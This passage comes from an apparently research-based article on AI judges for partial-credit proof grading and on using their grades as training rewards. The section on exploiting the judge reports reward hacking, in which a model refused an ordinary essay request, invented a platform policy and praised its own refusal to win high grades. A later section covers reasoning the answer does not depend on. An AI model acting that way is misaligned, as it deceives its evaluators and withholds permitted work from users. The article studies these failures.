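| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.92 | 1.77 | +1.46 |
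| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 2.28 | 1.70 | +1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.10 | 2.14 | +3.06 |

Mean absolute error can be misleading. When GPT-4o graded without the documents, its error fell by almost a point, but its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) stayed near 0, so it was no better at distinguishing stronger proofs from weaker ones.

The documents made some of the weaker judges worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. Most of the judges in the table were also too generous when they had the documents. The test's design may be partly responsible, since each damaged solution is still largely a copy of the reference solution, and a judge comparing the two will find much that matches.

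The gap between people and judges may be wider than the published QWKs indicate, which are 0.76 for the two people and 0.66 for the best method in the study's main comparison of grading methods. The judges' results imply that the human grades had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Two graders with that much spread would have an average squared difference of about 2 × 2.3² = 10.6 by chance. The two people's actual average was about 1.19, which should give a QWK near 0.89. The published 0.76 could be lower because it is an average over the six problems. With only 48 solutions, an agreement rate of 85 per cent also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

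The team also had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, insert specified errors into solutions. It revised each solution until its own check accepted the result twice in a row, for at most five rounds. When experts graded 50 of these solutions, 83 per cent of the intended grades were within a point of the experts' grades. The judges' QWK was about 0.07 higher on machine-made solutions than on human-made ones. A model can therefore supply test cases cheaply, but people have to check them, and these cases may make a judge look better than it is.

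### Making the judge argue for every grade

Ospanov and colleagues also tried to improve the judges. Their method, MABGrader, treats choosing a grade as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying them all and returning to the best one so far. In MABGrader, each of the eight possible grades is a machine.

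1. The model writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7.
2. The same model then rates how fair each justification is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Once every grade has a rating, the program chooses which one the model should rate next. It picks the grade with the highest priority, where priority = average rating + *c* × √(2 ln *t* / *N*). Here *t* is the number of the round, *N* is how many ratings that grade has had, and *c* is 0.25.
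4. After 16 rounds, the method settles on a grade.

Suppose the model has rated the case for a 5 four times, always at 0.75, and the case for a 3 once, at 0.5. In round 12 the 5 has a priority of 1.03 and the 3 has a priority of 1.06, so the model rates the 3 again. The formula raises the priority of grades with few ratings so that the model reconsiders them before ruling them out.

The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 runs using ProofGrader's prompt. Both received the reference solution and the marking scheme, which MABGrader requires.

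| Model | QWK, majority vote | QWK, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

The paper's headline gain of 26.4 per cent in QWK is the average of four models' relative gains, which range from 0 for DeepSeek to 39 per cent for Qwen. The three models that improved had all been too generous, and their bias shrank considerably. DeepSeek had been slightly harsh. The strict prompt and the extra grading stage that Ma and colleagues tried also helped only judges that had been too generous. MABGrader may work partly because it forces the model to consider the case for a low grade.

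### How far people agree elsewhere

People agree fairly well when they only have to say whether a proof is right or wrong. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains verdicts from 13 human judges on 5,062 proofs written by AI models. All the judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs received verdicts from two judges, who agreed on 90.4 per cent of them. If each judge makes mistakes independently with probability *p*, the agreement rate is (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which puts *p* at about 5 per cent. The true error rate is higher if judges tend to miss the same subtle errors.

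Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. By contrast, the mathematicians who marked proofs out of 10 mainly had difficulty deciding how much an error should count. A right-or-wrong verdict requires only one decision about severity, which is where to draw the line between a minor omission and a failure, and the instructions to the judges covered that in detail.

An AI judge can be as good as a person at judging whether work is right or wrong but much worse at giving partial credit. GPT-5 matched human right-or-wrong verdicts 90.8 per cent of the time, about as often as a second person did. On Trojan-Bench, its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for partial credit was only 0.56, even with the marking scheme.

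Ma and colleagues' experts scored proofs from 0 to 7 and came within a point of each other on 87.5 per cent of them, close to the 85 per cent for Trojan-Bench. These rates look similar to the 90.4 per cent for right-or-wrong verdicts, but they count small differences, such as a 6 against a 7, as agreement.

### Generous judges, strict prompts and informal language

Judges can also grade university-level proofs too generously. *QEDBENCH* covers 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Seven AI judges and 48 human experts graded proofs written by five models, with the experts spending more than 1,000 hours in total. Each problem has a course marking scheme, which requires textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations, and an expert scheme, which allows a proof to skip steps that a specialist would find trivial.

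On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the judges inflated scores by up to 0.18 (Claude Opus 4.5), 0.20 (DeepSeek-V3), 0.30 (Qwen 2.5 Max) and 0.36 (Llama 4 Maverick), equivalent to 1.3 to 2.5 points on a 7-point scale. A proof needs 0.9 to pass, which allows only minor faults of exposition. Llama passed 90.2 per cent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 per cent, so it treated many substantial errors as minor ones. These judges are now old. The experts used only the expert scheme, so if their grades differ from an AI judge's grades under the course scheme, the difference could come from the judge's mistakes or from the change of standard.

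A single sentence in the prompt can have the opposite effect. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested judges on a 35-point computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had graded each script, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. With a neutral prompt, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was only 1.64 points away from the average of the two human grades.

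That comparison favours the judge, because averaging two graders cancels some of their individual quirks. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also treated the judge as a third grader and calculated, for each student:

*d* = (judge's distance from grader 1 + judge's distance from grader 2) / 2 − distance between the two graders

If the average *d* is below 0, the judge disagrees with the human graders less than they disagree with each other. Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54. GPT-5.5 averaged +0.19, with a margin of error that included 0, although its mean absolute error of 2.43 had looked better than the human figure. Claude Opus 5 averaged +1.13, which is clearly worse than a human grader.

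The researchers then replaced the neutral opening with a strict one that included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Of 17 open models, 14 then made errors at least three times as large as the disagreement between human graders, and three of those gave almost every student 0. The written explanations did not always show the error. In two runs that the team checked by hand, 20 and 43 per cent of the zero scores came with an explanation that listed partial credit. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic became harsher but kept grading.

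On a second exam, taken by 1,038 machine learning students, the same strict opening made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better. Most of those seven had been too generous on this exam, and the strict opening happened to offset that. A prompt that works on one exam can therefore fail on another.

Training on human grades was more dependable. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams. For students whose work the models hadn't seen, mean absolute error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 points on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. After training, harsh prompts changed the error by at most 0.32 points.

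A judge should also ignore wording that doesn't change the content. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions and reworded each answer in three ways: with grammatical mistakes, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. Two older open models, told to ignore style, graded the answers from 1 to 10. In essays, informal answers scored 1.90 points lower with one model and 1.20 lower with the other. In mathematics, only one of six comparisons was statistically significant, a drop of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing.

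The models gave nearly all the maths answers close to full marks, and their scores did not correlate with the human graders' scores. The test therefore can't show whether informal language makes a judge treat a slip as a conceptual error.

### A validation procedure

These studies suggest the following checks before anyone relies on a judge for partial credit.

1. Have two people grade the same sample independently, without seeing the judge's output. They should record each error and its type as well as the score. With 200 solutions, the margin of error on an agreement rate of 85 per cent is about 5 points either way.
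2. Make matched copies of correct solutions that differ in one planted error. One copy gets a slip, and another gets a conceptual error at the same step. A, B and C on the ladder problem form such a set. The points that the judge takes off each copy show how it weighs the two errors.
3. Put the same error early in one copy and late in another. B's slip comes in the first triangle. If a solver gets the height right and then adds 64 and 225 to get 279, the cable again comes to 16.70 m. Under the marking scheme for the ladder problem, both solutions should score 3 out of 4.
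4. Reword some solutions without changing the mathematics. The score should stay the same, so any change shows how much of the difference between matched copies could be due to wording.
5. Include correct answers with unsound reasoning, as in the VAIR tests, because a judge that checks only the answer would pass the other tests too easily.
6. Run the judge several times on each solution, and repeat the test with a prompt that a different instructor has written. Check that the written reasons match the scores.
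7. Compare the judge with the two people separately for each type of error, using the third-grader formula.

There is some evidence that an error's position affects how accurately a judge grades it. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared six open models with teaching assistants on 92 software design diagrams, each with 40 items to mark. Accuracy was 85 to 89 per cent overall, but only 55 to 60 per cent on items about a part of the system that the question introduced at the end. Those items may just have been harder, so a test should put the same error in different positions. The models' grading errors on single items also partly cancelled out in the totals, so an accurate total doesn't mean that students are getting accurate feedback.

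For each type of error, the judge should differ from the human graders by no more than they differed from each other in the last step. If the two people differ by half a point on slips and two points on conceptual errors, a judge that is two points off on slips should fail, even if its overall error matches the human figure. How much the judge deducts for a conceptual error relative to a slip should also fall within the human graders' range.

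The reliability of a threshold of this kind depends on the graders used to set it. In the computer vision exam, the average difference within a pair of graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points, so a judge could pass against one pair and fail against another. Using several pairs and also setting an absolute limit is safer. In the example, Judge Y fails because all the human grades were 6 and 2. If one of two graders had given 5 and 3, Y would have matched that grader exactly.

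### When people disagree about severity

Human scores are the right target by definition if the judge is meant to reproduce the marks of a particular exam. For other purposes, agreement with human graders is only indirect evidence that the judge is correct. Habibullah and colleagues say of their own best models that less disagreement with the graders makes a model more reliable, but not necessarily more correct.

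Averaging the human scores is misleading when graders disagree about severity. The two Putnam graders who argued over one wrong detail wanted to give 8 and 2. A judge that gave the average, 5, would have an error of 0, even though neither grader would have accepted that score. The third-grader formula doesn't solve this. The judge would be 3 points from each grader while they were 6 points from each other, so *d* would be −3, and the judge would appear to be much better than a person. A judge can therefore get an excellent result by choosing a score halfway between the graders' scores when they disagree about severity.

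Some disagreements of this kind follow a pattern. Tran, Dolgun and Demirhan (2021), in *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures*, discuss two radiologists who classified 85 breast films. One classified nine films as "suspected cancer" that the other called benign, and the reverse happened only once. If they had agreed that all nine were benign, their QWK would have risen from 0.67 to 0.72. The first radiologist was probably more cautious and used a lower threshold for suspecting cancer. A judge trained on the average of their verdicts would learn a threshold that neither used.

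When human graders disagree on a score, it is better for them to agree first on where the error is, whether the claim is false and what depends on it. Whoever is responsible for the exam, such as an Olympiad problem captain, then decides how many points to deduct for such an error, and the judge's score should match that decision. *QEDBENCH* had a third expert settle disagreements, which also produces a score that someone is prepared to defend. If nobody can settle the disagreement, the test should keep both human scores and report how often the judge matches either one.

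Planting errors avoids part of the problem, because the test's designer knows what is wrong. But graders can still disagree about how much to deduct. The two Trojan-Bench graders gave the same score only 58 per cent of the time, even though the designers had chosen each error to match a set deduction.

One criterion of severity is whether an error would mislead the solver on other problems. A tester can check this without relying on graders' opinions by giving the solver more problems and seeing which errors recur. A judge that rates severity well by this criterion should give the recurring errors its most severe ratings.

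## Using the grade as a training reward

When the solver is a model in training, the grades affect which errors recur. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and the grades serve as rewards that make some of those solutions more likely in future and others less likely. The model learns only from its own attempts, so training can reinforce a bad habit that happens to get high rewards.

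A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the four ladder solutions form a group and the reward depends only on the answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and D get advantages of +1 and B and C get −1. The table repeats the calculation for other scoring rules.

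| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Fail for any error | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Share of steps before the first error | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Severity-weighted deductions | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Additive marks, divided by 4 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |

Training with answer-only rewards (first row) makes D's equal-steps rule more likely and B's correct method less likely. Training with additive marks (last row) does the opposite. Failing a solution for any error also makes D's rule less likely, but it gives B the same −0.58 as C, so a slip counts against a correct method as much as a false rule would.

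The severity-weighted deductions penalize B only lightly. C and D lose 25 points each, which lowers the average so much that B, with a deduction of 5, ends up close to A. A heavy penalty for conceptual errors can therefore make training discourage slips less when both kinds of error occur in the same group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also remove severity from the advantage. Suppose a group consists of three copies of A and one of B. B's additive mark is 3 out of 4, and its advantage is −1.73. C's additive mark is 1, but if C replaces B, its advantage is also −1.73. When a group contains only two different grades, the advantages depend on how many solutions got each grade, not on how far apart the grades are. Without the division, B would be 0.75 marks below its group's average and C would be 2.25 below.

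Partial credit helps most on hard problems. In a group of one B and three Cs, every answer is wrong, so an answer-only reward gives each solution 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Additive marks give B an advantage of +1.73. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that this matters early in training, when most attempts are poor and partial credit can still rank the bad, partial and nearly complete ones.

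Basic GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole text of a solution. Additive marks therefore make B's arithmetic error, "100 − 36 = 54," more likely along with its correct method, while answer-only rewards make both less likely.

### Why answer-only rewards can still favour sound reasoning

Answer-only rewards may still favour sound reasoning on average, even though D's +1 makes them look harmful. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that they do, provided that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer.

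Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. In a large group, the mean reward is:

μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β

A sound attempt earns α on average, so its expected advantage is (α − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. An unsound attempt has an expected advantage of (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives:

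expected advantage of a sound attempt = (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

expected advantage of an unsound attempt = −*p*(α − β)/σ

Because each reward is 0 or 1, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). If α is greater than β, the first expression is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

The ladder group fits the formula. A is the only sound solution, so *p* is 1/4, α is 1 and β is 1/3. The formula gives +1 for A and an average of −1/3 for the three unsound solutions, which matches their individual values of −1, −1 and +1, with the +1 going to D. Because the result covers only the average across unsound attempts, a particular bad method can still have a positive expected advantage, as does any method that succeeds more often than the group average.

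The effect also depends on the gap between α and β. The table assumes that a quarter of the attempts are sound and that 90 per cent of those reach the right answer. The other 10 per cent might miscopy the answer in the last line.

| Chance that an unsound attempt gets the right answer | Expected advantage, sound | Expected advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.31 | −0.44 |
| 50% | +0.61 | −0.20 |
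| 80% | +0.20 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.48 | +0.16 |

If the answer is easy to guess, or the model remembers it from earlier training, unsound attempts succeed nearly as often as sound ones and the effect disappears. The effect reverses in the last row. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce bad reasoning when a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers.

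Training on varied problems can restore the gap. If a model also trained on the 13 m ladder problem, D's rule would help it on one problem and hurt it on the other.

Wen and colleagues compared an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version that another team had trained on answer-only rewards. They gave both models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The original model caught up as the number of attempts grew when only the answer had to be right, but the trained model stayed ahead throughout when the reasoning also had to be sound. The benefit was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics questions. A small AI model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

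They also ran this kind of training. From the first training steps, sound reasoning became more common among the correct answers. After about 180 steps, the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The formula suggests why this could persist. Once nearly every attempt reaches the right answer, attempts with sound reasoning and attempts with flawed reasoning receive almost the same reward.

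### When the answer doesn't need the written reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found less encouraging results. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with answer-based rewards on 40 tasks such as number puzzles and matrix manipulation. They measured how much the model's answer depended on its written reasoning, and whether another model could recover the answer from that reasoning alone. During training, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning on 19 tasks and became harder to recover from it on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

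In a second experiment, they trained the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and on average slightly better. On the other tasks, final accuracy was 18 points higher when the model was trained with reasoning. So on some tasks the model was apparently learning to produce the answer without help from its written reasoning.

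This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' argument. If the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, a right answer is equally likely after sound or unsound steps. The gap between α and β is then 0, so training won't tend to improve the steps. The two studies also measured different things. Neither of Yu and colleagues' measures tests soundness, because a reader may be able to recover the answer from a solution that skips or muddles some steps.

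On eight tasks with low scores, the reasoning improved on both measures when the model first trained on a small number of worked explanations from a stronger model. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, without reducing accuracy.

### Training on a grade from 0 to 10

Mang and colleagues tested a reward based on the reasoning. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 9,000 maths problems. One copy got 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the other, a judge compared the whole solution with a marking scheme for the problem and graded it from 0 to 10, and the grade was rescaled to between 0 and 1. They trained both with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which doesn't use group-relative advantages, so the ladder calculations don't apply exactly.

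To build the judge, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem and use it to score sample solutions. They then trained another 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores. The schemes target the faults the researchers had found in correct answers, for example by requiring the solver to check conditions and connect the steps explicitly.

| Result | Answer-only reward | Reward from 0 to 10 |
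|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| The same, with reasoning that Gemini accepted | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that didn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The exam has only 30 problems, so the second row is a rise from about 8 problems to about 19. The last row may be a side effect of the second copy writing longer solutions with fuller working, which give more opportunities for slips. Fewer unexplained jumps and more harmless slips is an improvement if the aim is to avoid bad methods.

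But Gemini wrote the marking schemes, scored the examples that trained the judge, and judged the final solutions. A model that had learned Gemini's preferences could therefore look better than it was. Mang and colleagues had people check a sample of the solutions, and Gemini's verdicts matched theirs about equally often for the two copies (87.9 and 88.4 per cent).

The human verdicts in that sample show a smaller improvement than the table does. People judged 152 of the answer-only copy's 403 right answers unsound (38 per cent), and 153 of the other copy's 457 (33 per cent). The comparison could understate the benefit, because these counts include trivial flaws and the other copy may have solved harder problems. Still, most of the gain in this sample came from additional sound solutions rather than fewer unsound ones.

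The error counts in the table may exaggerate the fall in miracle steps, because Mang and colleagues left out solutions to which Gemini had given full marks. They reasoned that the reward could not have corrected the flaws in those solutions, but a model trained to earn high grades will probably write more solutions with such hidden flaws. The trained judge certainly missed some flaws, since 17.6 per cent of the solutions it graded 10 were unsound.

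Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the marking schemes and how much from the stronger model behind them, because only one copy benefited from Gemini's knowledge of the problems. They didn't test Gemini as a judge without schemes because they considered it too expensive.

The effect of severity is equally hard to isolate, because the two rewards differed in whether they considered the reasoning at all, how many levels they had and what lost points. A judge that failed every unsound solution might have reduced miracle steps just as much, but Mang and colleagues did not test one.

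### Credit up to the first error

Another approach rewards only the correct part of a failed solution. In *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the whole solution earns 1 if its answer is right, even if some steps are wrong. If the answer is wrong, a separate model finds the first faulty step. The text before that step earns 0.5, and the rest earns 0. The advantage of each part is its reward minus the group average, with no division by the standard deviation.

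If the four steps of the ladder problem are equally long, B, which goes wrong at step 2, has an average reward of 0.125 over its text, and the group average is (1 + 0.125 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.53. A and D get +0.47 throughout, and C gets −0.53. B gets −0.03 for its first step and −0.53 for the rest, so its correct choice of method is barely penalized. In a group of one B and three Cs, that first step would get +0.47 and everything else −0.03.

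Liu and colleagues compared this reward with three others on eight sets of maths problems. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Answer only | Answer mixed with average step score | Share of steps before the first error | Credit for the correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

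The third reward resembles the first-error rule for scoring solutions, except that right answers always get full marks. It beat the answer-only reward on only one model, and only slightly. It used the position of the first error but gave the same advantage to the correct opening and the faulty remainder. Attaching the credit to the correct text worked better, with gains of 1.4 to 1.9 points over answer-only rewards.

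The researchers offer another reason to value correct openings. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. Some of these successes may have come from extra tries, because the model got 32 new tries from each opening, or as many as 1,024 per problem.

The first version of the reward was also easy to exploit. It rewarded the text before the first faulty step, so the model learned to split a long faulty step into many short ones, with more of them coming before the error. Liu and colleagues largely prevented this by not rewarding the last part of the text before the error, a stretch as long as the question.

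This reward depends on where the first error is but not on how serious it is. If B had made a conceptual error at step 2 instead of a slip, its reward would have been the same. D keeps full credit for its false rule because its answer is right.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) ties the step rewards to the answer even more closely. Its reward model estimates *h*, the chance that a step is the first to make the right answer unreachable, and the step earns log(1 − *h*). A step with *h* = 0.1 earns −0.11 and one with *h* = 0.9 earns −2.30. The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the solution ends in the right answer.

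Some of the other step rewards they tested kept rising during training while accuracy fell, and their own reward was more resistant to this. But severity here means only a step's effect on the answer. The reward model learns from examples in which every solution with a right answer is treated as having no fatal steps, so an example like D would teach it that the equal-steps rule is safe.

### Rewarding steps, answers or both

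Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that ran much too long. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards. Accuracy was measured on 1,319 test questions. The last column shows the share of solutions, on 45 questions, with no contradictions, invalid moves or unsupported jumps in their reasoning. It is not based on GPT-4o's label of valid reasoning.

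| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 |

The process reward produced the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. This contradicts the paper's abstract, where process-only training has better step validity than outcome-only training. With the process reward, the model tended to write too many steps and to repeat and contradict itself. Each matching calculation earned credit even if the solution as a whole was incoherent.

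A little outcome reward seems to have helped with validity, but the evidence is weak. The scores of 0.22 and 0.60 represent only 10 and 27 valid solutions. Palandye and colleagues also trained only one model for each reward, so chance could explain the odd result that the mixture with 10 per cent process reward did worse than no process reward. They suspect that the two signals conflicted.

A reward that compares calculations would largely miss D's false rule, as would any check on intermediate values. It would also penalise B twice for one slip, because the height and the cable length are both wrong. This kind of process reward can therefore score D above B, just as an answer-only reward does.

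### Letting a serious error override the rest

Some developers build error severity into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the content reward falls to 0 if a response fails one essential item or only partly satisfies two. Otherwise, lesser items can raise or lower it. *V-Rubrics* (2026) includes items for specific pitfalls, and one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for everything else the response did well.

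If a valid method for the height is essential, C and D get 0, while A keeps 4/4 and B keeps 3/4. The advantages are then +1.26 for A, +0.70 for B and −0.98 for both C and D. This ranking suits a developer who wants to discourage false rules, but it makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If the judge wrongly decides that A's method is invalid, A's advantage drops to −0.58 and B's rises to +1.73, so training pushes the model towards the solution with the slip and away from the perfect one.

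In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) sort the items for grading medical answers into four levels: nice to have, should have, must have, and contraindication. Their system gives more weight to the kinds of item that the model often fails, but limits these adjustments so that a minor item can't outweigh a comparable one from a more serious level. They tested the system with fixed weights, but not without the severity levels.

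The training experiments described here show that having the judge look at the reasoning can help, but not how much of that help, if any, comes from penalizing conceptual errors more than slips. Measuring that would require training two copies of a model with the same judge and the same lists of errors, and changing only the points deducted for each kind of error. None of the experiments included this control.

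### How models learn to exploit the judge

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in an exam, because the model can learn to produce solutions that trigger them. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Rewards rose during training, but scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

One cause was that the judge gave credit for things the answer didn't do. In one case, a patient who had received a stent asked how often to have check-ups and whether this varied by region. The marking scheme required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking.

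To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular item and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the item required, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. Both judges gave credit less often when the required content was missing, but most answers still received credit without it.

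One grading error can make training reinforce an answer it would otherwise have discouraged. Suppose a judge using the additive marks accepts D's equal-steps rule as a valid method. D then gets both marks for the height and scores 4. Its advantage rises from −0.45 to +0.82, and B's falls from +0.45 to 0, although B's score hasn't changed.

To fix this, Fan and Yoon ask the judge three questions about each item: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The item gets the lowest of the three scores. D's height would score well on presence but should score badly on support. Removing both these checks and a cap on unsupported claims lowered results by 1.22 points on one medical test and 2.59 on another. Each result comes from a single training run.

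A judge that reasons before it grades seems a natural defence. A team at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), using general instructions, such as requests for essays, rather than mathematics. They took a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades from 0 to 9. They then used those judges to train other models and had the large model grade the results.

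| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large model (100 is perfect) | What happened to the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | the large model's grades eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking schemes | 89.72 | the same |
| 4B, reasoning, learned only from the grades | 85.10 | the same |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the large model's reasoning too | 85.94 | the large model's grades rose to a high level |
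| 8B, reasoning, learned from the large model's reasoning too | 89.34 | the same rise |

A judge's agreement with the standard did not predict how well it worked as a training reward. Models trained with the highest-agreement judge exploited it, while models trained with a judge almost four points lower received high grades from the large model. The marking schemes improved agreement but did not prevent exploitation. A judge can therefore pass a validation test on existing solutions and still be a poor source of rewards.

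One of the successful models, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, had learned to get high grades by deception. Asked for an essay on becoming successful, it refused, invented a platform policy that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used the same strategy in more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. The large model kept giving these answers high grades even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

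The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. This small model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6 per cent on a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5. So a second AI judge, even one from a different developer, is not enough to confirm that training has worked.

This trick is harder in mathematics because a program can still check the final answer, but the reasoning has no such check. A model could learn to present a false rule in a form that the judge usually accepts, and its grades would rise just as they would if its reasoning had improved. Developers should therefore have people read samples throughout training, including solutions with full marks. They should also plant slips and conceptual errors in the model's latest solutions and test the judge again, since its original validation used solutions written before the model began adapting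 to it.

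## Testing whether the reward changes how faithful the reasoning is

Reading samples and retesting the judge can show whether a model's written steps have become sounder, but not whether the model uses those steps to reach its answer. A reward could improve the written solutions while the model still finds its answers some other way.

Papers often merge three questions about written reasoning: whether the steps are valid, whether a reader could derive the answer from them, and whether the model's own answer depends on them. Solution D shows how these questions can have different answers.

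| Solution, and how the model got its answer | Steps valid? | Could a reader derive 17 m? | Does the answer depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, worked out as written | yes | yes | yes |
| A, with 17 remembered | yes | yes | no |
| D, with the 8 taken from the equal-steps rule | no | yes | yes |
| D, with 17 remembered and the rule added to fit | no | yes | no |
| "Use Pythagoras's theorem twice", with 17 remembered | yes | no | no |

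The two versions of D have identical text, so a careful marker would fail both, and a reader could get 17 m from either. We can tell them apart only by experimenting on the model.

Papers also use the word "faithful" for different properties. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls reasoning faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is close to soundness. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Faithful Reasoning Rate", the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps. Both versions of A would count as faithful by that measure, including the one whose answer the model remembered.

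### Cutting the reasoning short

In their study of 40 tasks, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured dependence by interrupting the model.

1. The model writes its reasoning and its answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off after one token, then after two, and so on, and make the model answer immediately each time.
3. They record *p*ₖ, the probability of the original answer after *k* tokens, and compare it with *p*, the probability after the whole text.

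score = average of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*) over all *k*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In bits, it runs from 0 when the two probabilities are equal to 1 when one is 0 and the other is 100 per cent. Suppose a model writing A gives 17 m a probability of 5 per cent until it has written the last of its four steps, and 95 per cent after that. If we cut the reasoning only at the ends of steps, the divergences are 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and the score is 0.54. A model that had memorised the answer and gave it 95 per cent throughout would score 0.

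After training with answer-only rewards, 18 of the 40 tasks had scores below 0.1, meaning that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. Gains in accuracy were only weakly correlated with changes in this score (0.17), and that correlation could be due to chance.

Useful reasoning can still get a low score. For example, if a model derives the answer halfway through and spends the rest of the text checking it, the checking adds nothing to the score.

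### Giving only the reasoning to a second model

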